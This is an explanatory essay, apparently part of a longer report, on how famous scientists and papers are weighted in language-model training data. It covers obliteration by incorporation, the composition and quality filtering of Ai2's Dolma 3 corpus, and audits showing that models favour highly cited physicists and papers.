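Marx and Cardona report that Grigory Landsberg and Leonid Mandelstam discovered Raman scattering in Moscow at almost the same time as Raman, and that Adolf Smekal had predicted it in 1923. Yet "Raman" appears in the titles of more than 50,000 papers, while the Russian term, "combination scattering", turned up 324 times. Every paper on Bose–Einstein condensation similarly repeats Einstein's name.

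### Ideas that lose their author

Merton also described an opposing process, *obliteration by incorporation*, in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source and may eventually stop naming its author. Few physicists who use general relativity today cite Einstein's 1915 work.

Marx and Cardona compared citations of Einstein with mentions of him or relativity from 1900 to 2005. They found 18,067 papers that cited him and 123,196 records in the physics database INSPEC with "Einstein", "relativity" or "relativistic" in the title, abstract or keywords, or 6.8 mentions for every citing paper. Because "relativistic" can describe any fast particle, the search matched many papers that aren't about his theory. But it also found papers that depend on his work without containing his name, which every ranking in books and on Wikipedia leaves out. The gap is far wider for older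 ideas. Green's function, a tool for solving differential equations that George Green published in 1828, had 34,013 mentions and 29 citations.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, detected the process automatically. They used a statistical model of topics to find phrases that clearly refer to one discovery, such as "quantum discord", and then counted the papers that used the phrase without citing the work behind it. Across 343 topics in physics, the founding papers received on average about one such hidden citation for every explicit one. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation received 8.8. (Meng and colleagues consider the figures for single papers provisional, because their method assigns credit to topics and then has to divide it.)

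They also found that twenty years after a discovery, papers that mentioned it were about 20% less likely to cite its source. The chance that a mention included a citation had almost no correlation with a topic's citation count (0.02), but it was clearly lower for topics mentioned more often (a correlation of −0.61). Much of the credit goes to reviews and textbooks instead. For most of the topics examined in detail, about 60% of the hidden citations came with a reference to another paper that did cite the original.

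Einstein's name therefore appears in text unrelated to his physics because he is famous, while writers who use his physics often leave his name out because the work is so familiar. These errors partly cancel in a total count of his name, but the count still gives too much weight to biography and quotations and too little to working physics.

### What a thousand derivations teach

From text by or about Einstein, a model can learn what he found, how he found it, or how he wrote. The text covers these unevenly, and special relativity is an example.

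Most textbooks explain what he found, often with a clock made of light. A pulse bounces between two mirrors a distance L apart, and at rest a round trip takes 2L/c, where c is the speed of light. If the clock moves sideways at speed v, the light has to follow a longer, diagonal path. During half of a round trip lasting a time t, the light travels ct/2 while the clock moves vt/2. By Pythagoras

(ct/2)² = L² + (vt/2)²

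and therefore

t = (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

This time is longer than 2L/c, so the moving clock runs slow. At 60% of the speed of light, a tick takes 25% longer. To follow the argument, a reader needs only school geometry and the assumption that light travels at the same speed for everyone.

Suppose a corpus contains Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, which is about 9,000 words long, and a thousand textbook derivations of 2,000 words each. The paper makes up 0.45% of that text. Another thousand derivations would only restate it, as the 40 documents explaining F's paper do. Counting all this text as Einstein's would give a combined factor of about 2,700 instead of the 176 for his own papers, and would overestimate his contribution to the tail by a factor of about 15.

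The derivation also leaves out Einstein's years of failed attempts, which a textbook author who already knows the answer has no reason to include. It starts from an assumption that took Einstein years to accept, and it uses a light clock that isn't in his 1905 paper. Gilbert Lewis and Richard Tolman published the light clock four years later. Einstein's paper opens with a puzzle about magnets. Moving a magnet past a wire and moving the wire past the magnet produce the same current, yet the theory of the time explained the two cases differently. He then asks what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time. In a 1922 lecture in Kyoto, he recalled that this question came to him after a conversation with his friend Michele Besso, and that he finished the theory five weeks later.

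His own papers don't include much of that history either. The 1905 paper has no references, and its only acknowledgement is to Besso. The paper is much better evidence of how he wrote, but it is in German, so a model trained mainly on English has learned his style partly from his translators.

Text about Einstein may be better than text by him for learning how he made discoveries. Historians have reconstructed his reasoning from letters, including some from 1899 in which he was already questioning the accepted physics of moving bodies. They have also studied his mistakes, such as the theory of gravity he published with Marcel Grossmann in 1913 and gave up two years later. A model could learn from such accounts how a good physicist notices an inconsistency, or when to abandon an approach, and might apply those lessons to problems Einstein never saw.

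Even textbook derivations can be useful in this way if they vary. In 1910 Vladimir Ignatowski derived the equations of special relativity without assuming anything about light, mainly from the requirement that the laws of physics look the same to all observers in steady motion. Experiment must then determine the speed that appears in the result. Comparing this derivation with the light clock shows which assumptions the conclusion depends on, and physicists have used the same kind of symmetry argument in many later theories. Hermann Minkowski's restatement of special relativity as the geometry of a four-dimensional spacetime is an even better example. It made no new predictions, and Einstein at first thought it superfluous, but he later needed it to build general relativity.

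This is a good argument against treating all restatement as worthless, but it supports giving extra weight to variety rather than volume. A thousand textbook derivations might contain a few dozen different approaches, and the 500th light-clock derivation adds almost nothing to the first. Histories and letters are more varied but much scarcer, and the 28% figure for books that mention relativity suggests that much of the writing about Einstein contains little about his reasoning.

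It is also uncertain how reliable Einstein's methods were, even for him. He spent most of his last 30 years searching for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and never found one that worked. A model that learned his way of thinking from his letters would also learn from the ones he wrote in those decades. Models trained only on text from before relativity offer a more direct test, because they can't repeat the theory from their training data.

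## How much scholarly text goes into an open training corpus

Einstein's estimated share of 1.8 words per million applies only to scientific text, but language models also learn from other material, such as forum posts, shopping pages and computer code. Developers decide how much of the training data is scholarly and which documents to discard or repeat. Most keep those decisions private, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, publishes its own. Its Dolma 3 corpus contains the training data for its *Olmo 3* models, released on 20 November 2025.

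### Dolma 3 by source

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives two sets of figures. The *pool* is the 9.31 trillion tokens of text that remained after cleaning. The *mixture* is the 5.93 trillion tokens that Ai2 prepared for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by leaving out parts of the pool and repeating others.

| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | Share of pool | Mixture (billion tokens) | Share of mixture | Upweighting factor |
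|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 87.4% | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.87 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 10.4% | 805 | 13.6% | 1.30 |
| Code | 137 | 1.5% | 409 | 6.9% | 4.7 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 0.37% | 152 | 2.6% | 7.0 |
| Papers from the preprint server arXiv | 21.4 | 0.23% | 50.8 | 0.86% | 3.7 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 0.04% | 2.5 | 0.04% | 1.07 |

The upweighting factor is a source's share of the mixture divided by its share of the pool. For academic PDFs it is

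(805 / 5,930) ÷ (972 / 9,310) = 1.30

and adding the arXiv papers raises it to 1.35. Books have no row of their own. Some are probably among the PDFs, since about 1.5 million of those run to more than 64,000 tokens, the length of a short book, though theses and long reports can be that long too.

This factor differs from a scientist's overrepresentation factor. If Ai2 had multiplied the weight of every paper by 1.35, each scientist's share of the academic text and their factor among scientists would have stayed the same. The weighting changes the balance between papers and web pages. The mixture contains 83 tokens of academic PDFs for every 100 in the pool, but only 55 for every 100 tokens of web pages, so papers gained about 50% relative to the web. This slightly increases the amount of text by scientists relative to text about them, much of which is on web pages.

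Counting tokens instead of documents makes a larger difference. Academic PDFs in the pool average 9,600 tokens, while web pages average 840. So although PDFs are 1% of the pool's documents, they contain 10% of its tokens, and a prior weighted by tokens gives them ten times as much weight as one weighted by documents.

The academic share has grown quickly. Academic papers made up 58.6 billion of the about 3.9 trillion tokens in Ai2's previous corpus, or 1.5%, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The PDFs that replaced them make up 13.6% of the new corpus. Other developers have also increased the academic share. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a mixture with a larger academic share than Nemotron 3 Nano, the NVIDIA model whose recipe it started from. Web text still dominates, and is the largest source in both pretraining stages of *ZGCM-1*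 (2026), an open model for mathematics and search.

"Academic" is a loose label, however. Placeholder Labs, which compiled academic text from several open corpora, applied a stricter filter to Dolma 3's PDFs and kept 35.2 million documents (35% of the PDFs) with 418 billion tokens (43% of the tokens). If the same proportion holds in the mixture, clearly academic PDFs make up about 5.8% of it, and arXiv papers bring the total to 6.7%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the filter also required cleanly extracted text and may have removed real papers with badly scanned pages.

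### Before the pool

The factor of 1.30 covers only the last step, and much of the selection happened earlier. Ai2 began with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and 9.7 billion of them (3.8%) reached the pool. For the PDFs, Ai2 ran its own crawler, starting from academic sites and paper repositories. It collected 238 million unique documents, and about 101 million of them (42%) reached the pool. On these figures, a PDF was 11 times as likely as a web page to reach the pool.

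That comparison overstates the PDFs' advantage, because Common Crawl saves the same pages repeatedly. When Ai2 later searched its partly cleaned web collection for exact copies, it found that 67% of the documents were duplicates. If the raw crawl had the same proportion, a PDF's advantage over a distinct web page would be a little under fourfold, still larger than the 50% gain between the pool and the mixture.

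The cleaning rules also removed some scientific papers. Ai2 kept only English documents, which excluded the German originals of Einstein's 1905 paper and Mendel's 1866 paper. A model can learn from the translations only if someone has posted them. Another rule discarded PDFs with more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. This presumably removed many accounts and price lists, along with some papers whose main contribution was a set of measurements.

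### Copies and paraphrases

Ai2 removed duplicates from the web collection in three steps. Removing exact copies cut it from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Removing near-identical documents, such as one article under two different site headers, cut it to 9.8 billion. Finally, Ai2 deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words, from inside documents, keeping at least one copy of each.

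These steps greatly reduce the weight of a famous text that many sites have copied word for word, but they don't remove paraphrases. Suppose a crawl contains 100 copies of an English translation of Einstein's 1905 paper, along with the thousand textbook derivations from the earlier example. The copies make up 31% of the combined text. If deduplication leaves only one copy, the paper's share falls back to 0.45%, while all thousand derivations stay because their wording differs.

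A few extra copies of the paper would probably remain after deduplication. Ai2 looked for near-identical web documents only within each of 32 batches, so two slightly different copies in different batches would both be kept. It also processed the PDFs separately from the web pages.

Some developers remove less duplicate text. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small, fully documented model whose training data combines two filtered web collections, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, without removing the overlap between them. Each collection keeps only pages that its own quality filter rated highly, so a page can count twice if both filters rated it highly.

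Ettinger and colleagues point out that the number of copies of a document is a weak sign of its quality. Removing duplicates discards that information. Ai2 accepted the loss because it planned to repeat good documents later, using a classifier to identify them. A text's weight in the mixture therefore depends more on how the classifier scores it than on how many people copied it.

### Classifiers that reward explanation

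FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, is the best-documented example. Its developers had the language model Llama 3 rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5, trained a much smaller classifier to imitate those ratings, and ran the classifier over the whole web collection. They instructed Llama 3 to rate how useful a page would be for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels", according to the prompt printed in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). A three-point page may have flaws such as "concepts that are too complex for grade school students". A four-point page resembles a textbook chapter, with exercises and solutions, and its concepts must not be too advanced for those students.

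Few papers that announce a discovery would score four points, while a good school textbook chapter on the same discovery easily might. The cut-off for inclusion is usually three, which allows some harder material.

Developers still use these instructions. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) applies them to other languages, adding only a mention of the language. The instructions for *Biomed-Enriched* (2025), a dataset of biomedical articles, raise the teaching level to college, but the top mark still requires an easy-to-follow style and no "overly complex content".

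A document's style can raise its educational score even when the information stays the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the original information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from NVIDIA. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from about 1.2 to 1.6 with the other two. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the documents went from a score of two or lower to passing the usual cut-off of three.

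Rewriting also raised the average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier in all 26 subject areas tested. Scientific pages already scored among the highest before rewriting, so a filter of this kind favours scientific subjects.

Part of the problem comes from the language models that supply the original ratings. Three master's students rated 100 of the documents under the same instructions and scored them 0.77 points lower on average than Llama 3.1 did. The typical gap is probably smaller, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose documents whose scores changed most after rewriting. The rewriting model may also have accidentally changed some of the content. None of this work tested research papers directly, but it suggests that an encyclopaedic summary of a paper could outscore the paper itself.

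For Dolma 3, Ai2 trained a different classifier, which compares a page's wording with examples of good and ordinary text. The good examples came from four datasets: OpenHermes-2.5, which contains instructions and answers; ELI5, from a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations suitable for a five-year-old; and two collections of chatbot conversations. The ordinary examples came from a general web crawl. A page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer to a question, which new research seldom does.

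During pretraining, Ai2 used this classifier only on web pages. It added PDFs and arXiv papers separately, so a difficult paper could be included even if it didn't resemble a forum answer. The classifier mainly determines which web pages restating a result the model is trained on, and how often.

### Repeating the best pages

Ai2 sorted the web pages into 24 topics and ranked those in each topic by quality score. It then set how many times each page would appear, up to a limit of seven. In one example schedule, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are left out and the top 5% appear seven times. In smaller experiments, this method worked better than including the top quarter of pages once each.

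Web pages in the pool appear 0.55 times on average, so a page that appears seven times gets nearly 13 times the weight of an average one. It also gets about 8.5 times the weight of an average academic PDF, token for token. Papers gained weight relative to web pages in general, but they lost a great deal relative to the pages that the classifier rated highest, and the 1.30 in the table does not show that loss.

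Suppose that the thousand derivations of special relativity are spread evenly over the quality range, that the illustrative schedule applies to them, and that pages between the two extremes appear once. The schedule removes the lowest 400, includes the top 50 seven times each, and includes the other 550 once. The total falls from 1,000 derivations to 900, and 39% of those are copies of the same 50 pages. A model learns about special relativity from nearly as much text as before, but with less variety. If varied restatements are the useful ones, this makes the corpus worse for learning special relativity, although pages from the lowest 40% may not have taught much physics.

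Ai2 chose the shares of topics and sources by training many very small models on different mixtures, measuring how well each predicted the correct answers to test questions, and using the results to estimate which mixture would do best. The chosen mixture gave science and software pages much more weight than they have on the web, and slightly worsened performance on 13 of 54 test tasks. The weight given to academic text therefore depends on how much it improves answers to questions in mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. Ai2 didn't judge the importance of the research, so even an important paper contributes nothing to the calculation if no test question covers its ideas.

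Developers have repeated trusted sources in training data since at least GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI trained that model on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over and on most of its web crawl less than once, so Wikipedia made up 3% of the training text. In Dolma 3's mixture, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%, and they appear less than once on average.

Repeating an entire mixture, by contrast, leaves each source's share unchanged. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the largest OLMo 2 model went through its mixture 1.5 times and the two smallest went through it once. The largest model was therefore trained on each famous paper more often, along with everything else in the mixture.

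### Rewritten text and the final stages

After pretraining, Ai2 trained the models on another 100 billion tokens of selected data, a stage called *midtraining*. Academic PDFs made up 5% of the midtraining text, down from 13.6% in pretraining, although they were 11% of the pool available for midtraining. About 58% of the midtraining tokens came from sources that Ai2 labels synthetic, such as exercises, questions with answers, and worked reasoning, most of which language models generated.

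*Textbooks Are All You Need*, a 2023 paper by Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft, popularized synthetic textbooks. It described a small programming model trained partly on textbooks that GPT-3.5 wrote. Ai2 used the same idea in several forms. It used the language model Qwen3 to rewrite mathematical web pages, which yielded 5.6 billion tokens, and an older Qwen model to write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. The mixture includes 3 billion tokens of these questions and answers, more than the 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks used in pretraining.

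Using a model to rewrite text adds weight to results that are already well explained. A theorem with a Wikipedia article and a dozen tutorials can reappear in thousands of synthetic exercises, but the model can't rewrite a result that exists only in one difficult paper unless a developer selects that paper.

Ai2 tested synthetic rewrites of web text from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC collection and kept only the question-and-answer pairs. The other kinds, including condensed web pages and lists of facts, did worse than ordinary web text.

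Papers appear again in the last stage, which teaches the models to handle long documents. About a third of its tokens come from long academic PDFs, and the rest repeats the midtraining mixture. Almost half of the PDF text comes from documents into which Ai2 had inserted synthetic tasks about their contents. Some of the inserted passages are summaries, dialogues between a professor and a student, or explanations in the style of Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. Even in this stage, then, a good deal of the original research is accompanied by restatements of it. This stage also leaves out PDFs longer than 64,000 tokens, which would exclude J's monograph in the toy population.

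Over all three stages, the smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on 6.08 trillion tokens, of which academic PDFs made up 13.6%, the same share as in pretraining alone. The late stages are too short to change that share, but they can affect the model disproportionately. Midtraining added less than 2% to the training text and raised the smaller model's average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8, while its score on multiple-choice science questions rose from 64.0 to 67.2. The larger gain came in the area where the synthetic data most closely resembled the test. For one dataset, Ai2 generated 100 variations on each of the 7,500 training problems of a mathematics benchmark.

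Other developers increase the share of papers and other long documents towards the end of training. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), a paper on a small model for classifying and searching text, reports that educational and technical PDFs grew from 4% of the tokens in the first stage to 20% in the third. Because the later stages were short, PDFs supplied only about 5% of the total. Token counts don't measure the effect of this late increase, which depends on how strongly a model's behaviour reflects the last text it was trained on.

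### No breakdown by author

None of these figures shows which scientists wrote the text. Applying the central estimate for Einstein to the 856 billion tokens of PDFs and arXiv papers gives about 1.5 million tokens by him, or one in every four million tokens of the mixture. The real number could be much lower, because the English-only rule removes his early papers, or higher if his translated essays appear on many web pages. The same method gives 21 million tokens about him in scholarly text, not counting the rest of the web.

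Dolma 3 is public, so somebody could measure how much of its text each scientist wrote. They would need to match each PDF to a bibliographic record, divide the credit among co-authors, and find the papers that sit on ordinary web pages. Counting names, as Mozafari and colleagues did, is much easier but doesn't separate a scientist's own papers from text about the scientist.

Until someone does that work, the composition table supports only a modest conclusion about the tail. If upweighting academic text raised the frequency of transformative work by the same factor of 1.35, an assumed rate of one in ten million would become about one in 7.4 million. That factor is much smaller than the factor of more than 300 between reasonable definitions of "transformative". It is also probably an overestimate, because the steps with the largest effects favour explanations.

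### Books, journals and undisclosed mixtures

Copyright and licensing also determine which science gets into a corpus. Ai2's crawler follows websites' instructions for crawlers and doesn't bypass paywalls, so a paper in a subscription journal is available only if a free copy exists elsewhere. *ModernELECTRA* is stricter and uses only papers that are openly available for reuse. It takes only the Open Access subset of PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers.

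These limits probably most affect papers from the middle and later decades of the 20th century. More recent papers are often free to read, and works published before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States, though many aren't in English. Famous papers from the middle and later decades may be less affected than obscure ones, because teachers and enthusiasts have posted copies. If so, restricted access increases the relative weight of papers that were already well known, since neglected papers of equal quality are more likely to be missing.

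Books are harder to include. The original *Dolma* (2024) contained public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of free e-books that has few modern monographs. The Pile, an influential open corpus from 2020, also included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. The organization hosting Books3 took it down in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained.

In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. The defendant, Anthropic, agreed later that year to pay rights holders $1.5 billion. A company that can afford to buy and scan books may therefore have far more of them than an open project, which must also be able to share its corpus.

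Outsiders can't check how much scholarly text a model was trained on unless its training data is open. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes proprietary models, open-weight models and the few fully open ones, and warns that open weights don't mean open data. Developers usually give the date data collection ended, the total number of tokens, or the main kinds of source. The leading proprietary models of 2026 have no published table comparable to Dolma 3's.

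Models trained on much more text than Olmo 3 can't simply use Dolma 3's proportions, because there isn't enough academic text. Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model that Ettinger and colleagues use for comparison, was trained on some 36 trillion tokens, about six times as many as Olmo 3. Filling 13.6% of that with academic PDFs would take 4.8 trillion tokens, five times the academic PDF text in Ai2's pool. A developer could use each PDF about five times, which is within the four to seven repetitions that Ai2 treats as a reasonable limit. Otherwise it would have to buy access to books and journals, generate synthetic versions of the papers it has, or accept a smaller academic share.

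## Which scientists and papers models name

Dolma 3 has no breakdown by author, but researchers can look for overrepresentation indirectly by testing which scientists and papers a trained model can name. If much-discussed scientists take up more of the training text, a model should name them more often and get more details about them right. Audits of physicists, reference lists and co-authors have all found this skew, though its size depends heavily on how the researchers measured it.

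### Recognizing 100,000 physicists

In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) took 100,000 physicists from OpenAlex and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about each one by name. They requested the person's research areas, affiliations, main collaborators and major contributions, and told each model to reply "Not recognized" if it couldn't provide this information. They then checked the answers, so an invented profile of a real physicist didn't count as recognition.

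| Model | All physicists, men | All physicists, women | At least 10,000 citations, men | At least 10,000 citations, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.8% | 0.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.3% | 0.4% | 45% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 0.2% | 52% | 41% |

Claude was about 25 times as likely to recognize a man with at least 10,000 citations as a man from the full sample, and GPT-4o was about 63 times as likely. The three models' answers also agreed more for highly cited physicists than for the rest. Liu and colleagues also give match rates of 14.4% for Claude, 10.4% for Gemini and 3.0% for GPT-4o. These are too high to be shares of the same 100,000 people, so they may be shares of the profiles the models wrote.

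These ratios don't measure overrepresentation, because recognition is scored yes or no. Einstein and a living physicist with 12,000 citations can both get full marks, even though there is more text about Einstein.

Citations explain much, but not all, of the gap in recognition between men and women. After controls for citations, publications and career stage, the probability that Claude recognized a scientist was 2.3% for men and 1.5% for women, which reduced the ratio from 3.5 to about 1.5. Gaps also remained for Gemini and GPT-4o. Wikipedia had no significant gap after the same controls, which suggests that the models themselves add some disparity.

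The evidence on regions is less clear. With the same controls, Claude was 4.2 times as likely to recognize a physicist in North America as one in Asia. The ratio was 3.3 for GPT-4o and 2.5 for Gemini. But North American physicists were also 2.7 times as likely to have a Wikipedia biography, a slightly higher ratio than Gemini's.

Other tests complicate the result on gender. When Liu and colleagues reversed the task, giving a physicist's field, affiliations and publications and asking for the name, the estimated chance of a correct answer was 47% for women and 42% for men, with overlapping margins of error. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that Tian and colleagues found in 2024 that gender, ethnicity and country biases were weaker in paper recommendations than in actual citations, or even slightly corrected. A model can apparently be worse at describing women from their names alone and still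 be no less likely to recommend their work.

The physicist audit also offers some evidence that text about a person causes recognition. With the usual controls, having a Wikipedia page was associated with a 7 to 11 percentage point higher chance of recognition, a large difference given an average of one or two per cent. To get closer to a causal estimate, Liu and colleagues compared 53 physicists whose pages appeared between the training cut-offs of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 with similar physicists. Gaining a page was associated with a 27 percentage point rise in the chance that Claude recognized the physicist (95% confidence interval 17 to 37).

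That estimate probably overstates the effect of the Wikipedia page itself. Physicists often get a page after winning a prize or making the news, and those events also lead to other text about them. Adjusting for citations and career stage doesn't remove this problem. A cleaner experiment, which Liu and colleagues propose as future work, would add or remove text about particular scientists in an open corpus and retrain the model.

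### How repetition leads to recall

During training, a model predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model slightly to make the correct token more probable. A reference that appears in thousands of bibliographies produces thousands of adjustments in the same direction, whereas later text can easily undo the single adjustment from a reference that appears once.

To reproduce a reference exactly, the model has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token in a 20-token reference a probability of 95%, it reproduces the whole reference 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. At 99% per token, this rises to 82%. A small gain on each token therefore makes a large difference to the complete reference, and short references are easier to reproduce than long ones.

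To test the effect of repetition, Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained mistakes, and 17 matched no real paper. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75). Ten times as many citations added about 0.2 to a similarity score whose maximum is 1.

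In GPT-4.1's references, titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Niimi attributes this to text outside bibliographies, which often mentions a title or first author but rarely co-authors or the journal. Publication-year accuracy had almost no correlation with citations (0.04), perhaps because the model generated years that were merely plausible for the topic.

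Niimi also estimates that the transition to recall starts at about 90 citations and that recall is nearly perfect from 1,248. Both thresholds are very rough. The higher one is the lowest citation count among the near-perfect references in a small sample, and GPT-4.1 still gave the wrong year for papers with 12,218 and 19,612 citations. It also gave the second paper, an article on generative adversarial networks, a subtitle more typical of a survey. Several well-known papers on these networks have nearly the same title and authors, so repetition of one can interfere with recall of another.

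Citation counts only approximate how often a paper is repeated in GPT-4.1's training data, which outsiders can't search. But Niimi cites earlier work that found the same pattern, including a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues in which models answered factual questions more accurately when more of their training documents were relevant to the answer.

### References for 10,000 papers

Recall also affects which papers a model suggests. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers from 1999 to 2021. They asked it, without a search tool, for as many relevant references as each paper had cited, 274,951 in total. About 43% of the references it produced matched a record in SciSciNet, a large database of scientific papers. The matching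 rules were strict, so the share that were real is probably somewhat higher.

About 90% of GPT-4o's matched references were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year. More than 60% were among the most-cited 1%, over 60 times the share expected if papers were picked at random.

Most of that factor comes from human citation habits. A reference list is a size-biased sample, since a paper with 1,000 citations appears on 1,000 lists. Algaba and colleagues report that the top 1% made up more than twice as large a share of GPT-4o's references as of the papers' own. If GPT-4o's share was only a little over 60%, human authors had already overrepresented the top 1% by a factor of nearly 30, and GPT-4o roughly doubled that.

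Some of this doubling could be an artefact of the matching process. If GPT-4o recalls famous papers more accurately, its references to obscure ones will more often fail to match a record and drop out of the comparison. To test this, Algaba and colleagues compared GPT-4o's matched references for each paper with an equal number of that paper's most-cited real references. GPT-4o's references still had a higher median citation count, even though this comparison deliberately favours the human ones. The gap also remained when they counted only citations from the first five or ten years after publication.

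The same group had already found the preference in a smaller test on 166 machine-learning papers. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues removed the names from in-text citations and asked GPT-4 to supply the missing references. The papers came out after GPT-4's training cut-off, so it couldn't have memorized their bibliographies. Its preference for highly cited work persisted when the researchers controlled for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results, although their training data included the papers.

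In the larger study, GPT-4o also tended to name papers with short titles and one to three authors. Both tendencies are expected, because shorter references contain fewer tokens to get wrong. The median publication year of its matched references equalled that of the human ones, so the model wasn't simply naming older papers that had had longer to collect citations.

About a quarter of the references GPT-4o produced were to real top-1% papers, and 57% had no match. Anyone sampling from the model would have to deal with the unmatched references too.

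### Who worked with whom

Co-authorship is a harder test of recall because fewer documents discuss a scientist's collaborators than discuss the scientist. In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) selected 1,596 researchers spread evenly over ten disciplines and eight world regions. Half came from the most-cited quarter of their group and half from the least-cited quarter, and all had more than 100 citations. Kalhor and Mashhadi asked three models to list each researcher's top co-authors without searching the web.

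The table gives the average share of co-authors that each model found, checked against OpenAlex. The loose rule accepts surnames with a similarity of at least 0.6, so "Cheng" would count as "Chen". The strict rule requires at least 0.9.

| Model | Loose rule, highly cited | Loose rule, little cited | Strict rule, highly cited | Strict rule, little cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 35% | 33% | 10% |
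| Llama 4 Scout | 49% | 32% | 16% | 6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63% | 35% | 20% | 9% |

Kalhor and Mashhadi use the loose rule for their main results and conclude that the effect of memorization is at most a factor of two. Their stricter results contradict this, since with a threshold of 0.9, DeepSeek R1 found 3.3 times as large a share of co-authors for highly cited researchers as for less cited ones. The loose rule probably understates the gap because it accepts many wrong names for both groups.

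Kalhor and Mashhadi also left out responses that gave no names or stated that the names were made up. This probably narrows the gap between highly cited and little-cited researchers for Llama 4 Scout. Llama averaged 49% for highly cited researchers, 32% for little-cited ones and 44% overall, which implies that about 70% of the scored responses were about highly cited researchers. Llama apparently failed to answer more often for little-cited researchers, and those failures didn't lower its score.

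DeepSeek R1 and Mixtral had significant gaps in every discipline and region when measured against OpenAlex. When measured against the shorter lists on Google Scholar profiles, DeepSeek's gap was no longer significant in clinical medicine or, by a narrower margin, in Sub-Saharan Africa, and Mixtral's was no longer significant in North Africa and several disciplines. Kalhor and Mashhadi suggest that training data may be more balanced in these areas. That is possible, but a model that performs poorly on both groups would also have a small gap. Each discipline or region also contains only 160 to 200 researchers, so a moderate difference could easily fail to reach significance.

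### Newer models and search tools

The physicist audit's lead author has since tested newer models on citations. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing, all published after the models' training cut-offs, and removed every sentence containing a citation. The removed sentences contained about 133,000 citations. Six models then wrote a replacement for each sentence with the same number of references, given the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side of the gap.

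The models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers humans chose for the same type of citation. The highest ratios were 4.45 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.59 for GPT-5.1 and 3.58 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 were the newest models in the test and among the most accurate, with 82% and 71% of their references matching a record, compared with 40% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer models may therefore invent fewer papers but favor highly cited papers at least as much as older models do.

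Larger models don't seem to reduce the skew. DeepSeek R1, by far the largest of the three models in the co-author test, had both the best recall and the widest gap. But recall doesn't always rise with size, since Mixtral found more co-authors than the larger Llama 4 Scout. Neither audit compares models that differ only in size. The newest models that Liu and colleagues tested date from late 2025, so their results may not hold for the leading models of autumn 2026.

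Search could reduce a model's preference for famous papers more than scale does, because the model could look up obscure papers instead of recalling them. Liu and colleagues tested search's effect on tone. Without search, the six models wrote fewer critical citations than the human authors, 11% to 17% of the total compared with 19%, and often replaced criticism of one paper with an endorsement of another. In a follow-up test, GPT-5.1's tone was essentially unchanged when it had live web search. This doesn't settle whether search reduces the preference for famous papers, though Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that search agents still rely on what they learned in training.

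Some search methods themselves favor highly cited papers. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that starts with keyword searches and then follows the references in the papers it finds, up to three steps away. Following references can lead to a paper with 1,000 citations from any of 1,000 others, but to a paper with two citations from only two. The system later ranks the papers it found by how closely their text matches the query, which may reduce this skew but can't recover papers the search missed.

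However, language models don't inevitably prefer popular items. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) mentions a study by Lichtenberg and colleagues in which models recommending films favoured popular titles less than conventional recommendation systems did.

### Error or reasonable guess

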